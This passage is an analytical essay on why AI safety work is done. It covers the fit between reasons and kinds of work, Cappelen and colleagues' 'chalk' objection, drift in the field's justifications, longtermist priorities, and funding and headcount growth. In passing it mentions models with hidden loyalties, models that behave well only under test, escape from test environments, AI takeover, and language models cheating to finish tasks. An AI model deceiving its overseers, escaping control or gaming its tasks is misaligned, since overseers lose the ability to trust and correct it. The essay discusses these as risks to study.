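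The eight reasons can't simply be added together, because they aren't independent. If AI progress is gradual, then coups by companies, wars over superintelligence and permanent world governments all become less likely, along with accidents. So if each reason had a 10 per cent chance of being good enough to justify the work, the chance that at least one was good enough wouldn't be the 57 per cent that independence would give. Donors also fund particular projects, and most projects help with only some of the dangers.

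### Which reasons support which work

The next table covers six kinds of work. Each entry is a judgement about the overall effect, and someone could reasonably judge several of them differently. The table omits preparation because preparation gives some support to all six.

| Kind of work | Reasons that support it | Reasons that are neutral | Reasons that count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Accidents, gradual loss, ordinary harms | Misuse, races and war | Coups, lasting decisions |
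| Testing of models | Accidents, misuse, coups, races and war, ordinary harms | Gradual loss, lasting decisions | None |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Coups, accidents, lasting decisions | Races and war, misuse, gradual loss, ordinary harms | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Accidents, coups, races and war, ordinary harms | Misuse, gradual loss, lasting decisions | None |
| International agreements | Races and war, accidents, misuse, gradual loss, lasting decisions | Ordinary harms | Coups |
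| Research on AI welfare | Lasting decisions | Races and war, misuse, coups, ordinary harms | Accidents, gradual loss |

The reasons for doing safety work conflict most over alignment research, because a machine that reliably obeys can also replace a soldier who might have refused. International agreements are counterproductive only if they give one project or agency so much power that somebody could use it to take over. AI welfare research could make accidents and loss of influence more likely if, before people knew how to control AI systems, it led governments to grant those systems property or a right not to be switched off. The research might equally show that today's systems have no interests to protect.

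Counting the entries in a row is a poor way to choose, though. Suppose five dangers each have a 1 per cent chance of happening. A measure that cuts each chance by a hundredth lowers the total by 0.05 percentage points. A measure that cuts just one of them by a tenth lowers the total by 0.1 points, which does twice as much good.

### Do the same measures serve every risk?

Some longtermists think it hardly matters which danger is worst, because many measures help with several of them. An engineer who learns that her company faked a safety test needs the same legal protection as one who learns that its model secretly favours the chief executive. Slower AI development would give people more time to prepare for almost anything.

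Inspections are another example. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies. The prize is meant to reduce the risk that dangerous models leak or escape from test environments, but an inspector from a rival company would also have a strong reason to report a hidden loyalty.

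Some alignment researchers think this view goes too far. They think rules for catastrophic risks are very different from rules for autonomous weapons or discrimination, and that only some parts of one could be reused for another. A regulator can detect discrimination by comparing how often a hiring system rejects equally qualified men and women, then order the company to fix it. But a rule against catastrophes has to work before the first one happens. A rule for autonomous weapons has to bind armies, which civilian AI laws often exempt.

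The same disagreement comes up over technical methods. Self-driving cars usually hit things because they can't drive well enough, so someone who studies AI systems that behave well only during tests would be a strange choice to improve them. Researchers who favour shared methods reply that any model that misbehaves must do so on some inputs, and that a good way to find those inputs would help with both problems. That seems right for general bug-hunting, but a method for detecting deception in a model won't help a car that misclassifies a pedestrian as a bicycle.

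Most measures that help with many risks, such as whistleblower protection, incident reports and access for inspectors, give people information. Technical methods and legal standards transfer less well from one risk to another. It also raises a problem of honesty if researchers working on deceptive superintelligence describe their work as road safety. They may win support from people who would oppose the work if they understood it, and reviewers will judge it by the wrong standard.

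### When safety research does harm

A more radical objection is that safety work can make catastrophes worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, so she will fall further, and refusing her would be kinder.

They argue that AI safety could be like the chalk. They assume that AI will sooner or later cause a disaster, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse they expect the result to be. They conclude that safety measures make the first failure worse by postponing it until AI is more powerful. The argument requires only that later failures be worse on average. They present it as a puzzle and challenge the reader to say which premise is false.

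One reply is that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, so the disaster never happens. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because safety always depends at some point on fallible people, and because preventing every disaster takes far more precision than causing one. Even if the defences are usually stronger than the threats, one lapse is enough to cause a disaster. Another reply is that people could limit the damage when a failure comes. A third is that we should count all the consequences of safety work, including AI's benefits and what people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues think all three replies face serious problems.

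The argument relies heavily on disaster being certain. Suppose that an early failure is sure to kill 10,000 people without safety work, and that a later failure might kill a million with it. If nothing else happens in either case, safety work saves lives on average only if it brings the chance of the later failure below 1 per cent. That is a demanding standard, but it applies only if an early failure would end the danger. Real companies resume development after a failure. A world that refused safety measures would probably suffer the early disaster and then the later one, unless the first frightened governments into halting development.

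A more ordinary worry is that safety research makes dangerous products easier to sell. Suppose a company will release a model only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 5 per cent, and the chance is currently 20 per cent. If researchers reduce it to 4 per cent, the company releases the model, and the public faces a 4 per cent risk instead of none. But if the company would have released the model anyway, the same research cuts the public's risk from 20 per cent to 4 per cent.

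This is a good reason for independent researchers to avoid fixing faults that companies would fix for profit. They can do more by working on problems that companies gain little from solving, or by producing evidence that a model is dangerous, which makes its release less likely. The worry is most serious if models seem safe until they suddenly fail. If failures get worse gradually, people can see that a fix has stopped working. Those who doubt the accident argument because they expect gradual progress therefore have less reason to fear that safety research will backfire.

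### Have the reasons drifted?

When a community finds eight reasons for work it was already doing, it should be a little suspicious of itself. Garfinkel compared justification drift to a car's "check engine" light, which is a reason to look for a fault but not proof of one. He thought the effective altruists he was addressing had motives for favouring AI besides the arguments: it is fun to talk about, it is a surprising answer to the question of what matters most, and it had become part of their culture. They also got little correction from outside, and nobody can check today whether they have improved the distant future.

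He later told Lempel and colleagues that readers who noticed a gap in the accident argument may have assumed somebody had addressed it in a private document. They kept quiet, which made others think the argument had survived careful scrutiny.

In 2019, Tom Adamczewski traced how the reasons for working on AI safety had changed, in work he did at the Future of Humanity Institute. He found three elements in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*: a focus on alignment, the assumption of a sudden jump in one system's abilities, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. Much of the rest of the book's argument depends on the assumption of a sudden jump.

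Newer arguments dropped some of these elements. Paul Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace still focused on alignment but dropped the jump. Others turned to misuse, war between great powers, and competition that wears away what people value, none of which requires an alignment failure. Adamczewski complained that people had generally made the newer arguments in less detail, and he thought the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale. A reader who summarized his work added that it wasn't clear why those risks were specific to AI rather than common to any important technology. Adamczewski wanted researchers to say which argument actually motivated them, since the answer affects what they should work on.

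The obvious defence is that reasons should change when the evidence does. Nobody in 2014 could have cited the cyberattacks of 2026. The community's membership has also changed. Some people outside the group that read Bostrom and Yudkowsky were already worried in 2010 that criminals or governments would misuse AI, and many of them have since joined it. Others never thought a sudden jump was likely. Someone who gave it a 20 per cent chance and thought that was high enough to worry about hasn't had to abandon much of their original view.

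A change in the reasons given for a field is therefore only weak evidence against it. Suppose reasons shift in 80 per cent of fields that turn out to be important and in 95 per cent of those that don't. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that a field is important should drop to about 46 per cent after learning that its reasons have shifted.

The newer reasons for this work differ in how much support they have gained since people proposed them. The argument from misuse has grown stronger, because people warned of AI-assisted attacks years before the wave of autumn 2026. The argument about gradual loss of influence is much more detailed than it was in 2019, but there is hardly any more evidence for it. The objection that the risks aren't specific to AI is still a good one against treating pandemics as an AI problem, but a bad one against work on coups, because no earlier technology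 could replace the whole army.

The drift is most worrying when the conclusion never changes. A person who took up alignment because of the accident argument, stopped believing it, and now cites the risk of coups should probably be doing somewhat different work. If they are still doing the same research, the new reason may just be an excuse. Salaries make this more likely, since a research programme is hard to close once people depend on it for a living.

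### Why longtermists talk less about extinction

Longtermists discussed one such change in 2026. Ten years earlier, those who wanted to improve the very distant future had concentrated on events that might kill everybody. By 2026, many of them worried more about extreme concentrations of power, which would probably leave most people alive. One participant found this puzzling, because extinction seems the clearest case of something that can't be undone, while the effects of most political acts fade within years.

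Three changes in the world could justify the shift. Alignment looks more promising than it did, because language models understand vague requests and usually fail in ways people can recognise, such as cheating to finish a task. AI progress has been fast but continuous, which may give ambitious people time to plan a takeover without giving governments time to prevent it. And the US government seems less respectful of the separation of powers and more hostile to AI safety laws than people had expected.

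There are also less respectable explanations. The fight over OpenAI's board drew attention to the ambitions of AI executives, and American politics made democracy seem fragile. The danger of concentrated power is also easier to explain to outsiders than extinction, which gives longtermists a motive to emphasise it even if it isn't the greater danger. The participant who raised the question eventually gave somewhat more priority to risks other than extinction, but was nervous about this change, partly because everyone else was making it too.

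MacAskill replied that AI safety had never really been about extinction in the sense that matters most to longtermists. If AI took control, he thought there was a better than even chance, perhaps 80 per cent, that humans would survive past 2100, because keeping some of them alive would take a powerful AI almost no resources. He also thought an AI civilisation would spread through space. He put the chance of an event this century that permanently stops life from Earth from spreading through space at under 1 per cent, and the chance of an event that meaningfully changes how good that future is at over 50 per cent. He admitted that the second figure is lower if it includes only changes whose effects people can predict. Another participant disagreed, and thought extinction was the most likely result of an AI takeover.

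MacAskill offered a survey he had run in February at a summit on existential security as some evidence that priorities were changing. Respondents ranked nine areas by where they would send a highly capable person. AI-enabled concentration of power came top, just ahead of misaligned AI that seeks power. Biological risks came fifth and the wellbeing and rights of AI systems seventh. But only 16 people answered, and they had chosen to attend the summit and then to fill in the form, limits that MacAskill stressed. The survey shows that a few people close to the field rank concentration of power very highly, but not that longtermists in general do. Without an earlier survey of the same people, it also can't show that priorities changed.

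His estimate of how people divide their effort is more useful. He thinks effective altruists and the AI safety community put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing AI-enabled concentrations of power, after adjusting for quality. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on the latter, which fits his estimate. Suppose misalignment is three times as great a danger but has 30 times as many people working on it. If each new person's contribution shrinks in proportion to the number already working on the problem, the next person would do ten times as much good by working on concentration of power. The calculation is crude, partly because someone who audits models for hidden aims is working on both problems.

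### From under a hundred people to more than a thousand

In 2018 Garfinkel counted fewer than 100 people in the field, and this neglect was one of his best reasons for entering it. A later count found about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, of whom about 600 worked on technical safety and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. The later count covers organisations that work on AI safety, but it misses many academics and Chinese groups, lists only 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, and includes some people who mostly do other things. Garfinkel also counted only people concerned with very long-term effects. The field has clearly grown several times over, but these counts are too imprecise and too different in scope to give an exact multiple.

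Funding has grown even faster recently. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. According to Manifund, it committed $351 million in 2025. Manifund's figures for all major donors add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are too high because some donors give through others and Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion covers catastrophic risks in general.

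Whether this is enough depends on the size of the problem. Shulman and Thornley proposed spending at most $10 billion over ten years on AI safety and governance, and private donors may now be giving faster than that. The cautious version of Jones's formula would justify about $50 billion a year in the United States alone. AI companies still have few safety staff compared with the staff making AI more powerful. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

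The growth is also uneven. The 2025 count included one organisation devoted to lock-in risk, with two employees, and one that supported whistleblowers, with five. So alignment research is no longer neglected in the way it was in 2018, but parts of the field still are.

Much of the new money depends on the success of the companies the field is supposed to watch. The technology site TNW reported an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion in charitable assets. Giving away a tenth each year would provide $37 billion for all causes, but a fall in AI share prices would shrink that sum. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that other major donors are also heavily invested in AI. One commenter on Chen's questions shared an AI model's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that the leading companies would lose most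 of their value within two years, and would have guessed higher. Another thought this might not matter much, since safety funding would be less urgent after a crash.

Coefficient Giving has tried to deal with one conflict of interest. By default, it gives its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it won't profit from the policies it pays people to promote.

### Should society do more, and should a biologist switch?

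Garfinkel gave very different answers to these questions. He thought society was obviously doing too little, and told Lempel and colleagues that AI safety and governance should get at least five times what *The Boss Baby* had cost. If the film cost about $200 million to make and market, which is a guess, five times that is $1 billion. Donors expect to give more than that in 2026 alone, so spending has probably reached his minimum, though he never said the minimum was enough.

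He was much more reluctant to tell people to change careers. Interest, talent, experience and contacts all multiply what a person can achieve. He was comfortable encouraging machine-learning researchers, as well as policy people with a strong interest in computer science. But he worried that effective altruists were signalling that AI mattered far more than everything else, so people should drop other good work for it. He would not have pushed someone to switch to AI if they were drawn to designing better institutions or reducing the worst risks from climate change.

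Suppose an hour of skilled work on AI does twice as much good as an hour on pandemics. A biologist working on pandemics who would be only a third as productive in AI would do a third less good by switching, so she should stay where she is. A machine-learning researcher who would be hopeless in a virus laboratory should work on AI. Both can agree that society should spend more on AI.

Some longtermists disagree, and think nearly everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI, including most biologists. They point out that the field needs managers, writers and fundraisers as well as programmers, so few people are unsuited to all of it. They also think AI is far more likely than a pandemic to kill everyone. Their conclusion is reasonable for someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, but someone who finds the accident argument weak doesn't accept its main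 premise.

The kind of job matters more now than in 2020. Many AI safety research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and by one estimate 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish them in 2026. Someone who narrowly wins a place may add little, because the next applicant would have been nearly as good.

People who can decide where to spend the money seem to be scarcer. Coefficient Giving told applicants in a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that they would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. The claim is plausible, although recruiters have a reason to make a job sound important. Manifund's figures suggest that about 140 people, including support staff, will give away the $1.85 billion expected in 2026, or roughly $13 million each. A biologist who is good at judging other people's research might do more good in one of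 those jobs than as a mediocre alignment researcher, and could also fund better pandemic defences.
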